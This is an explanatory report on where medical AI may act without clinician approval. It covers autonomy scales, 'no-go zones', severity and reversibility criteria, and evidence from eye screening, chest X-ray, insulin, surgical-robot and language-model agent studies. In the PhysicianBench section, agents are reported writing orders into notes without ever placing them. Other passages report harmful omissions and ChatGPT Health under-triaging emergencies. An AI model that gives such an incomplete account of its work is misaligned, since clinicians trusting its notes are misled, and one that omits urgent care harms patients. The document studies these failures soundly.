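# Where AI should not act alone in medicine: setting limits by severity, irreversibility, human oversight, interpretability and fairness

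## What does it mean for medical AI to act alone, and what is a no-go zone?

Medical AI ranges from software that gives clinicians information to software that acts on patients without waiting for a clinician. For example, a man with high blood pressure might ask his clinic to renew his prescription. At one clinic, a program reads his record, finds no problem and suggests a renewal, and a doctor reviews the suggestion and signs the prescription. At another, the program does the same check but sends the prescription straight to the pharmacy. A pilot scheme in Utah has tried this second approach.

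The two clinics may be running identical code. If the program misses a recent blood test showing that the tablets would be dangerous for the man, the doctor who signs prescriptions at one clinic has a chance to notice before the man takes any. At the other, the program sends prescriptions itself, so no doctor has that chance, and the pharmacist may never see the blood test. Most renewal requests are appropriate, which makes the rare bad one easy to miss. According to an article in the trade publication Medical Device Network, the worry about such workflows is whether any person saw the decision while it could still be changed.

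### Who approved this case?

An autonomous action is a clinical action that takes effect without a clinician approving it in that particular case. This definition does not depend on how capable the software is. A crude rule that raises a drug dose whenever a reading crosses a threshold acts autonomously if nobody approves the change, while a far more capable system that writes a treatment plan and waits for a doctor's signature does not.

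In practice, "autonomous" is often used more loosely, as is "agent", the usual term for AI software that carries out several steps towards a goal. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) criticises the habit of calling tightly constrained systems independent agents when they depend on human oversight. This makes it hard to tell who is responsible when marketing overstates what a product does. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, warns that a single autonomy label can hide important differences, and recommends that developers report separately who approves high-risk actions and who can override the system. Approval is easier to check than a program's independence, because a hospital can look up whether a clinician released an order.

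Approving a general policy is different from approving "that particular case". A medical director might approve a renewal protocol in January, and the program might apply it in June to a patient whose kidneys have since begun to fail. The director never saw the patient, so the June renewal is an autonomous action. AMIA, the American Medical Informatics Association, distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves before anything happens, from a human "on the loop", who watches while the AI acts and steps in if needed. An action with a human on the loop is also autonomous, however attentive the supervisor, because it has already taken effect by the time anyone objects.

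### The scale from A0 to A4

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a five-level scale based mainly on who authorises what.

- A0 is informational support. The software gathers or displays facts and recommends nothing. A program that organises a kidney patient's laboratory results over time, one of the low-risk tasks in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, would sit here.
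- A1 is advisory decision support. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR*, a legal paper on automated decisions, describes a suitable example: a tool that labels a photograph of a skin lesion benign or malignant, so that a health professional can look at both the photograph and the label and then make the diagnosis.
- A2 is human-confirmed execution. The software prepares an action that is ready to go, and a person releases it. According to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a guide for leaders of academic medical centres, a tool from the health-records company Epic can search a patient's data by itself and fill in a set of orders in advance. If a clinician has to sign each set, that is A2.
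- A3 is bounded delegated action. The software acts by itself inside fixed limits. Abramoff, Tobey and Char, in *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, give the example of a system that diagnoses diabetic retinopathy, the damage diabetes does to the retina, at the point of care and without human oversight.
- A4 is adaptive autonomous management. The software runs part of a patient's care over time and changes course as the patient changes. A program that reads home blood pressure measurements week after week, raises a dose, swaps one drug for another and decides when to order the next blood test would be at this level.

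Two of the steps between levels matter most. The first is from A1 to A2, where the software starts to produce things that someone can execute, such as a finished order instead of a suggestion about what to order. In the prescription example, the doctor who signs is working at A1 if he types the prescription himself, and at A2 if the program has filled it in and he only has to sign it. Liu and Liu require his authorisation at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case.

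That authorisation disappears between A2 and A3. Liu and Liu call this point the delegation boundary, where autonomous action begins. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, likewise treats drafting a set of orders for approval and placing an order as different levels of agency. The kind of failure also changes. When a clinician misreads a recommendation, the mistake takes effect only if the clinician acts on it. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* warns that failures in systems that act are faster, harder to trace and more likely to set off further harm before anyone notices.

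Bitterman and colleagues published an early alternative scale in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2020, modelled on the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, list its steps as data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. They object that every medical algorithm depends on the many people who designed it and supplied its data, so it is very hard to say what "autonomy" means for such a system. This objection applies to any scale that tries to measure independence in general, but much less to one that starts from whether someone approved the order for this patient, since that can be answered however many people built the software.

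*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also puts the critical transition at the step from advice to delegated execution, which it numbers Level 3. The agreement between two separate schemes is mildly reassuring, though both are conceptual proposals. Liu and Liu want independent evaluators to test whether different people would assign the same system to the same level.

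Liu and Liu treat moving up the scale as optional and expect that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some uses. Hospitals also seem to take the delegation boundary seriously. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026), which reports a discussion of autonomous AI for managing high blood pressure and of chatbots for mental health, found that many health systems were uneasy about going from some human involvement to little or none.

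### What a no-go zone is

A no-go zone is a use of AI, defined by task, patients and setting, in which the rules forbid the AI to act alone. In a no-go zone, AI may operate at levels A0 to A2 of the scale but not at A3 or A4.

A no-go zone is much narrower than a ban on the tool. If a regulator decided that no software may start a child on an antidepressant alone, a psychiatrist could still use software to check for drug interactions or draft the prescription. A ban would remove that help along with the danger. A no-go zone also differs from a "high-risk" class in law. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act, as Verdicchio and Perin summarise it, separated unacceptable risks from high ones and gave medical devices as an example of high risk. High-risk products may go on the market if their makers meet certain obligations, but no set of conditions allows software to act alone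 in a no-go zone while that zone stands.

People could easily confuse no-go zones with contraindications, the concept closest to them. A contraindication is a warning that a particular product is unsuitable for certain patients. For instance, the label of an eye-screening program might exclude people who have had eye surgery because the developer never tested the program on them. That limit applies only to that product, and a competitor with better data might not need it. A no-go zone covers every product that could serve the forbidden use, including products that do not exist yet.

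A no-go zone is provisional if it exists because evidence is missing, and a regulator could lift it once the evidence is available. It is standing if the reason for it, such as a view about who ought to make the decision, would still apply to a more accurate AI.

The ethical literature contains arguments for both provisional and standing no-go zones. Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, defend doctors' authority to decide only because it serves patients. They argue that doctors still need this authority today because AI tools have known limitations, such as biased training data. In their view, if some technology served patients better, limiting doctors' discretion would be justified, and using the technology might even become a duty. This argument can support a provisional no-go zone but not a standing one. Once the technology does improve enough,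 the argument counts against the no-go zone, which would then keep patients from better care.

Verdicchio and Perin oppose full automation, even though they accept that some diagnostic systems may already be at least as accurate as trained professionals. They argue that opaque systems deny patients their right to an explanation, and that a responsible doctor must take an active part in every decision. Greater accuracy would not resolve either concern. An equally good model whose reasoning a doctor could follow would resolve the concern about opacity, but not the one about responsibility. A no-go zone can therefore rest on several reasons, some of which will stop applying sooner than others.

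Whoever sets a limit should state the reason for it. If the reason is missing evidence, developers know that a good enough trial could lead to the use being allowed. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) proposes stages of this kind, in which a system first flags problems, then recommends actions while a human reviews every output, and finally acts within set boundaries under supervision. Each stage requires more evidence. If the reason is about who should decide, no trial will remove the limit, and it would be unfair to let a company run one in the belief that it might.

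### Why the limit applies to a use and not to a product

The same product can be safe in one use and unsafe in another, which makes it hard for regulators to sort products into safe and unsafe. Liu and Liu assign a level to each combination of task and action within the workflow where a hospital deploys it, so one program can have several levels at once. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* likewise recommends that hospitals specify which of an agent's actions may run automatically, which need a clinician's confirmation and which the agent must escalate.

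A no-go zone can depend on the patient as well as the task. Jia and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose that a single tool should act alone on some patients' cases and only advise on the rest. For example, a program might be allowed to renew a prescription for an adult whose blood tests have been steady for years, but have to ask a clinician if the patient's kidney function has dropped since the last prescription.

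The setting matters too. In a September 2026 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, Joshua Sharfstein set out six first principles for overseeing AI agents. He is a former principal deputy commissioner of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026) reports that he begins by answering proposals to license agents as if they were clinicians. He points out that an agent is a product that a company sells for profit, and that in a single day it can affect the health of more people than any licensed clinician can. He also calls for independent checks on promotional claims, close attention to the conditions of use, and shared responsibility between regulators and clinicians.

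The principle about conditions of use is the one that bears on no-go zones. Sharfstein imagines an agent that adjusts blood pressure medication. It may earn a patient's trust when the patient's own physician recommends it, but the same software may carry greater risk when a company offers it widely to people who have no established relationship with a physician. Similarly, he says a counselling agent might help a person who uses it in moderation but harm someone who uses it more than 12 hours a day. He wants clinicians and professional organisations to work with developers to define which patients an agent serves, how it relates to human clinicians and how much access patients should have.

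Sharfstein is right to say "may", because this argument rests on plausible cases. A blood pressure agent is plausibly riskier for people with no doctor, but some of them would otherwise go untreated. People in the riskier setting could therefore also benefit most, and a regulator would need to compare the agent with the care they get now.

*ClinGuard* (2026), a governance framework for software that coordinates hospital care, grants autonomy separately for each combination of task type, care pathway version and hospital unit. Permission granted on one ward does not carry over to another, and it lapses when the hospital revises the pathway. This is careful, but someone has to grant a great many permissions and keep them current. Liu and Liu list the burden of implementation among the things evaluators still have to measure. A national regulator could hardly rule ward by ward, so it would have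 to draw its zones more broadly than a hospital needs to.

### Five criteria

Whether an AI system should act alone depends partly on how much its mistakes matter. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* compares two tools with the same level of autonomy, one that writes an internal administrative summary and one that explains a consent form to trial participants. A mistake by the consent tool matters far more.

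*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare* (2026) found the same mismatch on a larger scale. The study sorted 557 skills, which are ready-made sets of instructions for AI agents, by autonomy and by clinical impact. The most common level of autonomy, with 244 skills, covered bounded digital tasks such as writing a summary. The clinical impact of those skills ranged from none to driving the decision. Only 13 skills had one of the two highest levels of autonomy and produced output that drives clinical decisions.

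Five criteria recur in proposals for where autonomous action should stop. Severity is how much an error would harm the patient if it took effect. Irreversibility covers whether clinicians can undo an action (reversibility) and whether they can still bring the patient's care back to an acceptable course in the time left (recoverability). *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026) divides recoverability into detecting the failure, interrupting it, reversing or compensating for it, and limiting its consequences. Human oversight is whether a qualified person would check the specific output before it takes effect, with enough time, information and authority to reject it, and would in fact catch the error. Interpretability is whether anyone needs to be able to follow the model's actual reasoning, as opposed to an explanation that other software produces afterwards and that may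 not match it. Fairness concerns which patients would bear the errors, since a system that does well on average can still do badly for some groups.

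## Where does AI already act without a clinician, and how well does it do?

For decades, automatic defibrillators have delivered shocks with no doctor present. Three newer kinds of system now act alone in ordinary care, screening for diabetic eye disease, reporting normal chest X-rays and delivering insulin. Surgical robots that choose their own movements have so far worked mainly on animal tissue. Language-model agents attract more attention than any of these, but most of the evidence about them comes from simulations.

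### Screening for diabetic eye disease

A clinic that uses IDx-DR needs no eye specialist on site. A staff member photographs both retinas, and the software prompts for another attempt if the pictures are not good enough. It then reports whether the patient has more than mild diabetic retinopathy, the point at which American guidelines recommend an evaluation for treatment rather than another check in a year. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist. In 2018 the FDA authorised the system for adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. It was the first diagnostic AI in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to work without a clinician reading the images.

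*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind that decision. Ten primary care sites enrolled 900 people, and the sites' existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic images of the same eyes and scans of retinal thickness, which a reading centre in Wisconsin graded. The software was therefore judged against experts who had better images. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had the disease, and the software flagged 173 of them. It cleared 556 of the 621 who did not have it. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the company had discussed with the FDA beforehand.

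The software missed 25 people, but it flagged all 16 who had the most advanced form of the disease. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining the eye directly caught between 33% and 73% of cases by the same grading standard, though comparisons across studies are rough. The software could not give a result for 33 people because their photographs were too poor. Ten of them had the disease, so a clinic cannot treat "no result" as a negative result. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system, so it is good that an outside centre did the grading.

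The trial measured the software's agreement with expert graders, not whether flagged patients reached a specialist or kept their sight. A clear result also does not mean that the eye is healthy. The software did not flag 6 of the 11 people with enlarged optic cups, a possible sign of glaucoma, because it was not designed to look for them.

According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer of IDx-DR reports that over 1,000 clinics use it and accepts contractual liability for its results, an arrangement the review calls exceptional. A rival system, EyeArt, won FDA clearance in 2020. In August 2026, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the maker of another system, AEYE-DS, published three pivotal studies of it in more than 1,200 patients in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. *Mitigation of AI adoption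 bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a study at eight US primary care practices of a successor to IDx-DR that uses a cheaper handheld camera. This camera takes one picture per eye instead of two and covers less of the retina, so the 2018 accuracy figures cannot be assumed to apply to it.

### Reporting normal chest X-rays

Radiologists spend time reading chest X-rays that show nothing wrong. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report these X-rays without a radiologist. It issues a report only when it rates an X-ray as normal with very high confidence, and a radiologist reads all the others.

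In the best-known independent test, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023), ChestLink read chest X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Radiologists re-read all of the X-rays to establish the correct answers. ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1%) and 616 of the 617 with a critical finding. The hospitals' original reports had mentioned an abnormality in only 72% of the abnormal X-rays, perhaps partly because radiologists leave out findings that do not matter to the patient.

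Because ChestLink is cautious, it recognised only 120 of the 429 normal films as normal, so it could have taken over about 8% of the hospitals' chest X-rays. Despite a sensitivity of 99%, 10 of the 130 films it would have cleared, or one in 13, had something abnormal on them. That share is raised by the high proportion of abnormal films in this hospital population, and only one of the ten findings was critical, but no radiologist would have seen those films. The study was also retrospective, so no patient's care depended on the output, and it could not show what happened to people whose abnormality the software missed.

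### Delivering insulin

Closed-loop insulin systems act far more often than any screening tool. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm predicts where the level is heading, and a pump raises, lowers or suspends the insulin dose. A clinician approves the overall approach by prescribing the system and choosing its initial settings, but nobody approves the individual doses. Most systems rely on the user to announce meals, and they fall back to a preset dose or manual control if the sensor fails.

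*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown et al., 2019) did the most to establish the method in type 1 diabetes. The trial assigned 112 people to a closed-loop system and 56 to a pump and sensor that did not work together automatically. Over six months, the closed-loop group's time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71%, while the control group's stayed at 59%, a difference of about 2.6 hours a day. Time spent with dangerously low glucose also fell slightly, which matters because too much insulin can kill. This is stronger evidence than exists for the eye and X-ray systems, because the trial compared patients with and without automated treatment. But people in a trial have staff to train them and to call if the pump malfunctions.

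Automated insulin delivery has since extended to type 2 diabetes. Kudva and colleagues (2025) randomised 319 adults on insulin and found that 13 weeks of automated delivery lowered HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over recent months, by 0.9 percentage points, against 0.3 in the control group. In October 2026, the FDA extended clearance of another automated system, twiist, to adults with type 2 diabetes who use insulin (The Biotech Times, *Sequel Med Tech wins FDA clearance for twiist AID*, 2026).

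A month earlier the agency had cleared MODI, a product from the Israeli company DreaMed Diabetes that needs no pump. It takes readings from a glucose sensor and sends changes in insulin dose directly to people who inject themselves, according to *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI* (Pennic, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli startup develops injection-based diabetes app, receives FDA clearance* describes it as a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes. No clinician has to approve each change, but patients still give the injections themselves and can decline a dose. This offers some protection, though probably not much, because few patients can judge whether a dose is right.

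### Surgical robots

Most surgical robots copy a surgeon's hand movements and have no autonomy. Some can mill bone for a joint replacement without anyone steering the tool, but a surgeon approves the patient's cutting plan first, so they rank as A2 on the scale. A team at Johns Hopkins University has achieved greater autonomy in the laboratory.

In *SRT-H*, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a robot on recordings of surgeons operating on pig gallbladders. One model processes the video and issues short instructions in plain language, such as "place the next clip", and a second model turns each instruction into movements. When the robot misses a grasp, the first model can issue a correction. The team tested the robot on the 17-step stage of gallbladder removal in which the surgeon clips and cuts the duct and the artery. The robot completed this stage on all eight gallbladders without human help,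 though more slowly than an expert surgeon would.

Succeeding in all eight attempts is impressive because tissue varies from one animal to the next, but the result is also statistically compatible with a true failure rate of around 30%. The organs came from dead pigs, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing, and clipping the wrong duct would have had no consequences. An earlier Johns Hopkins robot, STAR, stitched intestine in live pigs in 2022, but an operator chose among the suturing plans it proposed. Neither experiment provides much evidence yet about how such a robot would perform in a person, where the anatomy may be inflamed or unusual and a surgeon may have to abandon the plan.

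### How far language-model agents have come

Each of the systems above does one task. A language-model agent could in principle take a history, choose a treatment and place the order, but researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately.

AMIE, a research system from Google, is the best-studied example of the conversational part. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) compared it with 21 primary care physicians in 100 invented cases, each with three visits. Trained actors played the patients by text chat, once with AMIE and once with a physician, in random order. Specialists who didn't know who had written each plan rated AMIE's plans at least as good overall. They judged 88% of AMIE's plans appropriate after the first visit, against 74% of the physicians', but this gap had closed by the later visits. They also found AMIE's treatment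 recommendations precise enough more often (94% against 67%).

This study measured the quality of plans. AMIE did not have to search a messy medical record or place an order, and the patients were actors, whom a bad prescription could not harm. The three visits were about two days apart, regardless of the interval in the script, so the illness progressed only in the script. In a separate test of medication knowledge, AMIE answered only 74% of the easier questions correctly even with drug references, while physicians answered 67% correctly.

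In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had AMIE interview 100 real patients before urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic in 2025. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it, but never had to. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. Raters who did not know the source found its diagnoses and plans similar in quality to those of the clinic's own staff, though the staff's plans were more practical and cost-effective.

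That is a good result for a first trial, but it is weak evidence for letting AMIE talk to patients unsupervised. If 3% of conversations truly needed to be stopped, there would still be about a one in 20 chance of seeing none in 100. The study excluded emergencies, pregnant patients, mental health complaints and people whose primary language was not English. The supervising physician corrected any errors with the patient straight after the chat. The staff had AMIE's transcript and list of diagnoses before they saw the patient, so their opinions were not independent of AMIE's.

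Carrying out the work in a hospital's record system has proved harder. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 100 tasks built from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. An agent has to search the patient's record, decide what to do, place the orders and write the note, which takes an average of 27 steps with the software's tools. Scripts then check whether the right orders exist in the record. The best of 12 models, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks on a single attempt. Given three attempts at each task, it completed 57% at least once but only 28% every time. The same agent with the same patient therefore sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on more than a quarter of the tasks, and a hospital would not know in advance whether it would succeed.

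Few of the agent's failures were outright wrong conclusions. More often, it got the general idea right but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. When it failed to carry out an action, it had usually described the correct order in its note but never placed it. A doctor reading the note could easily assume that the order existed.

The 46% needs careful interpretation because a task counts as failed if any part of it is missing, and Liu and colleagues compare models with each other, not with doctors working under the same rules. The figure also describes models from spring 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the best score has very likely risen. But a higher average would not by itself solve the problem of consistency, which matters more for a system that nobody is checking.

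Liu and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, warn against treating the AMIE and PhysicianBench results as a head-to-head comparison, since the first tests reasoning across visits and the second tests execution. They also cite *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that deal with patients directly. The agents completed 93% to 100% of their tasks but scored only 32% to 88% on triage quality, meaning how well they judged urgency. An agent can book an appointment correctly and still miss that the patient needs emergency care. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, because the benchmark used a panel of language models as judges, and they scored triage and safety more harshly than licensed clinicians did.

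*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) tested models on tasks that combined record searches with vague requests from doctors and unclear answers from simulated patients. Even the strongest models were far from reliable as assistants. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) cites an evaluation in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. It also cites an experiment in which people using a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people using their ordinary sources. Even a model that can produce the right answer may fail to convey it to a worried person who leaves out many of their symptoms.

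On October 22, 2026, Microsoft announced results, published in *Science*, for MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which one language model plays five doctors with different jobs. One argues against the favoured diagnosis, and another monitors the cost of tests. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) that the system diagnosed about 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against about 36% for physicians who were allowed to look things up. In one case, a patient had falls, weak legs and bleeding gums. GPT-5 on its own investigated a nerve disorder, while MAI-DxO connected the symptoms with a past gastric bypass and a diet low in fruit, tested for vitamin C and found scurvy.

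The gap is too large to explain away, but the comparison favours the AI because the physicians were generalists, who in practice would send many of these patients to a specialist (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). The test also consists of cases that journals published because they were unusual, so it cannot show how often the system would pursue a rare diagnosis such as scurvy in a patient who is merely tired. Most people who walk into a clinic are closer to that patient. Microsoft plans to let real patients use the system at a US medical centre.

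### Are deployed agents still tightly bounded?

Hospitals have given language-model agents much less freedom than one might expect from these scores. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* reports interviews with 20 developers, clinicians and other specialists in the United States, held between August and December 2025. Nearly all said the systems they knew required constant human oversight, and one put current autonomy at zero per cent.

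Accuracy was only one of the reasons the interviewees gave. Clinicians are liable for the outcome whether or not they follow the software, so they have little reason to let it act unsupervised. Several interviewees complained of inconsistency, including one whose agents, when asked which clinical trials a particular patient could join, sometimes found four and sometimes none. Others said that nobody knows which measurements would justify giving agents more autonomy. Even routine hospital tasks are hard to automate fully. Ordering a wheelchair, for example, involves nurses, doctors, administrators and many forms, so an agent that fills in the forms has done only part of the job. Agents were used mainly for paperwork such as clinical notes, billing and insurers' approvals, where a mistake is less likely to hurt anyone.

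IDx-DR had been working without a clinician's review for seven years when the study concluded, too broadly, that fully autonomous AI does not exist in clinical settings. The study most likely reached this conclusion because the interviewees were thinking of language-model agents and the sample leaned towards academic centres and technical people.

Events in 2026 have weakened the conclusion further. Utah began its prescription-renewal pilot, and the FDA cleared MODI. In June, UpDoc (2026) announced FDA clearance for what it called the first clinical AI platform for real-time patient care, though that description does not establish how much the software does unsupervised. ARPA-H, a US government health research agency, is also funding development of a heart-care agent that would adjust medication around the clock. Tech Times' *ARPA-H Funds First FDA-Authorized AI Agent to Manage Heart Care*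 (2026) noted in June that the FDA had not yet authorised any agent to deliver specialty care in this way.

Some AI systems now act without a clinician, but agents mostly remain tightly bounded. MODI adjusts one drug in one disease, and the Utah pilot renews prescriptions that a clinician has already started. In November 2026, Liu and Liu still described real-world deployment as early, with most agents doing administrative work.

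### What the accepted systems have in common

The systems that regulators have allowed to act alone all have a narrow task and a defined group of patients, features that have little to do with how advanced the systems are. A narrow task makes it possible to specify what a correct answer is, and a defined group means that trial results can help a clinic judge how the system would perform on its own patients. IDx-DR's authorisation excludes people already diagnosed with retinopathy, and ChestLink does not report on films it cannot classify with confidence.

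Each also has a measurable outcome. Insulin is the clearest case, because the next glucose reading shows within minutes or hours whether the last dose was about right. This may be why dose adjustment in diabetes has moved ahead of other long-term treatment. A closed-loop pump arguably belongs at A4, the highest level on the A0 to A4 scale. Regulators accepted it years before any general-purpose agent came close, which suggests that its autonomy was less of an obstacle than difficulty checking the result would have been.

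These features are not proof of safety. Regulators tend to ask for them, so approved products would share them even if another approach worked equally well. But they help explain why high scores have not led to approval for language-model agents. Nobody can list in advance every request that a general medical agent will receive, and it may take months to discover that a plan for a vague complaint was poor.

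The last shared feature, a route to a clinician, opens only when the system detects a problem. A positive eye screen leads to a specialist, and a doubtful X-ray goes to a radiologist. A closed-loop pump sounds an alarm, though usually to the patient or a parent rather than a doctor. A patient whom the software wrongly clears goes home, and the consequences depend on the disease. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly enough for next year's screen to catch it, but a missed collapsed lung may need treatment before morning.

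## How bad could an error be, and could it be undone in time?

Missing a collapsed lung is far worse than missing early retinopathy, so severity is a natural starting point for deciding where AI may act alone. Medical device regulators were grading severity long before language models existed.

### How regulators grade severity

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, describes risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. For example, a pump that often starts a vitamin drip a few minutes late may pose less risk than one that delivers ten times the right dose of morphine once in 100,000 uses.

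The probability of failure is hard to estimate for software. Engineers can measure how quickly a pump's motor wears out, but a programming fault is present from the first day and does harm only when a particular input triggers it. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators, acknowledges in *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) that there is no broad agreement on how to quantify the chance of software failure. It suggests assuming that the software will fail (a probability of 1), then estimating from other factors how likely the failure is to hurt someone. An assessor of a prescription-renewal program would assume that it will approve a dangerous renewal, then ask how often a pharmacist would stop it and how ill the patients who took the tablets would become.

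An earlier scheme, in IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), sorts software into four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest), according to the patient's condition and the role of the output. It does not take probability into account.

| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives care | Output informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
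| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A condition is critical if accurate or timely care is vital to avoid death or long-term disability. It is serious if mistakes could lead to an unnecessary biopsy or lasting damage but there is usually time to notice them. An output "treats or diagnoses" if it leads to action immediately or soon, "drives" care if it guides the next test or treatment, and "informs" care if it triggers no action in the near term. Skin cancer software is in Category IV if it decides whether a lesion is malignant, and in Category III if it tracks the lesion's growth to supplement a clinician's other information.

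The 2014 scheme comes closest to addressing autonomy in a note about lay users. If people without medical training use software for a serious condition without a professional's support, IMDRF treats the condition as critical. The scheme does not cover software that controls hardware, such as the algorithm in an insulin pump. The 2025 document does. In it, IMDRF asks assessors to describe how far the software acts without a user's approval, whether its output could lead to death or irreversible decline, and whether it is a single point of failure. The document supplements the 2014 categories but does not assign categories itself.

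A Category IV label means that an error could be catastrophic, but it does not by itself rule out letting AI act alone. The label reflects the harm that a wrong answer from the software could cause. It does not account for the benefits, which IMDRF expects regulators to weigh against that harm separately, or for what happens to the patient if nobody acts.

### When one fault reaches thousands of patients

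The number of patients a product reaches does not affect its category either, although IMDRF noted in 2014 that software spreads in many copies, often beyond its maker's control. Suppose that 100,000 patients a year ask to renew a drug that is dangerous to combine with one they have just started. If 5% of doctors do not know about the interaction, about 5,000 of these patients will get a dangerous prescription. If one program handles every request instead, and there is a 5% chance that it misses the interaction every time, the expected number is also 5,000. Multiplying probability by severity therefore gives both arrangements the same score, even though the actual number with the program will be either zero or 100,000.

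The bad outcome would also be harder to notice. A patient whose doctor makes a mistake may see a different doctor next time, but if every clinic runs the same program, the next clinic will repeat the mistake. Doctors sometimes spot a colleague's odd prescription because it differs from their own, whereas an error that every clinic makes looks like normal practice. At 100,000 patients a year, a fault that takes ten weeks to discover would reach about 19,000 people.

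Liu and Liu warn that shared faults may show up as small shifts across many patients, such as later escalation or gaps in monitoring, which incident reports can miss. Comparing a program with its own past performance doesn't reveal a fault that was there at launch. For high-stakes early deployments, they want hospitals to compare the AI's patients with similar patients managed by people, where feasible.

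Copying can also make errors faster to fix. Once the developer finds the fault, one update can correct every copy, while changing the habits of thousands of doctors can take years. Scale is therefore a better argument for a slow rollout than for a permanent limit. If a program may treat only 2,000 patients in its first months, it can harm at most 2,000 before anyone has checked the results.

### How severe are language models' errors?

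An accuracy score can count a forgotten leaflet and a forgotten cancer test as one error each. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) graded errors by the harm they could do. They took 100 cases in which primary care doctors had asked specialists for advice, disguised the patients' details and listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in response. Three doctors rated each action on a scale from 1, meaning that taking it could do severe harm, to 9, meaning that leaving it out could. The researchers counted an error as severe only if all three raters agreed.

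One study tested 20 language models and four AI tools made for clinicians. Following a system's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the system failed to recommend something the patient needed. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following even the worst system. But doing nothing is a weak comparison, because the usual alternative is the doctor's own plan or a slower answer from a specialist.

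The scoring was strict and often counted a step as omitted when the advice only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might provide without being told. The figures therefore probably overstate the danger when a doctor reads the advice, but less so when software acts alone, because nobody would fill in what it leaves out.

Another benchmark, *IatroBench* (2026), supports the same conclusion. All six models it tested scored higher for harm by omission than for harm by bad advice. Claude Opus, for instance, averaged 0.79 for omission and 0.16 for bad advice, on a scale where 0 means no harm. Opus also graded the answers, so its own scores may be unreliable. The pattern may arise because developers train models harder to avoid dangerous advice than to avoid unhelpful advice. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model with the worst omission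 score, Llama 4 Maverick, was not one of the two that the researchers had ranked as most safety-trained.

Failing to send someone to hospital can be the most severe omission. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, advises members of the public on how urgently to seek care, with no clinician involved. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) reports a test of 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), the tool advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

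This widely reported figure rests on only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The service missed no emergencies in a separate set of 128 responses about textbook cases such as stroke and anaphylaxis. In the asthma case, it identified the patient's rising carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. It seems to recognise fully developed emergencies better than those still developing, when treatment can help most.

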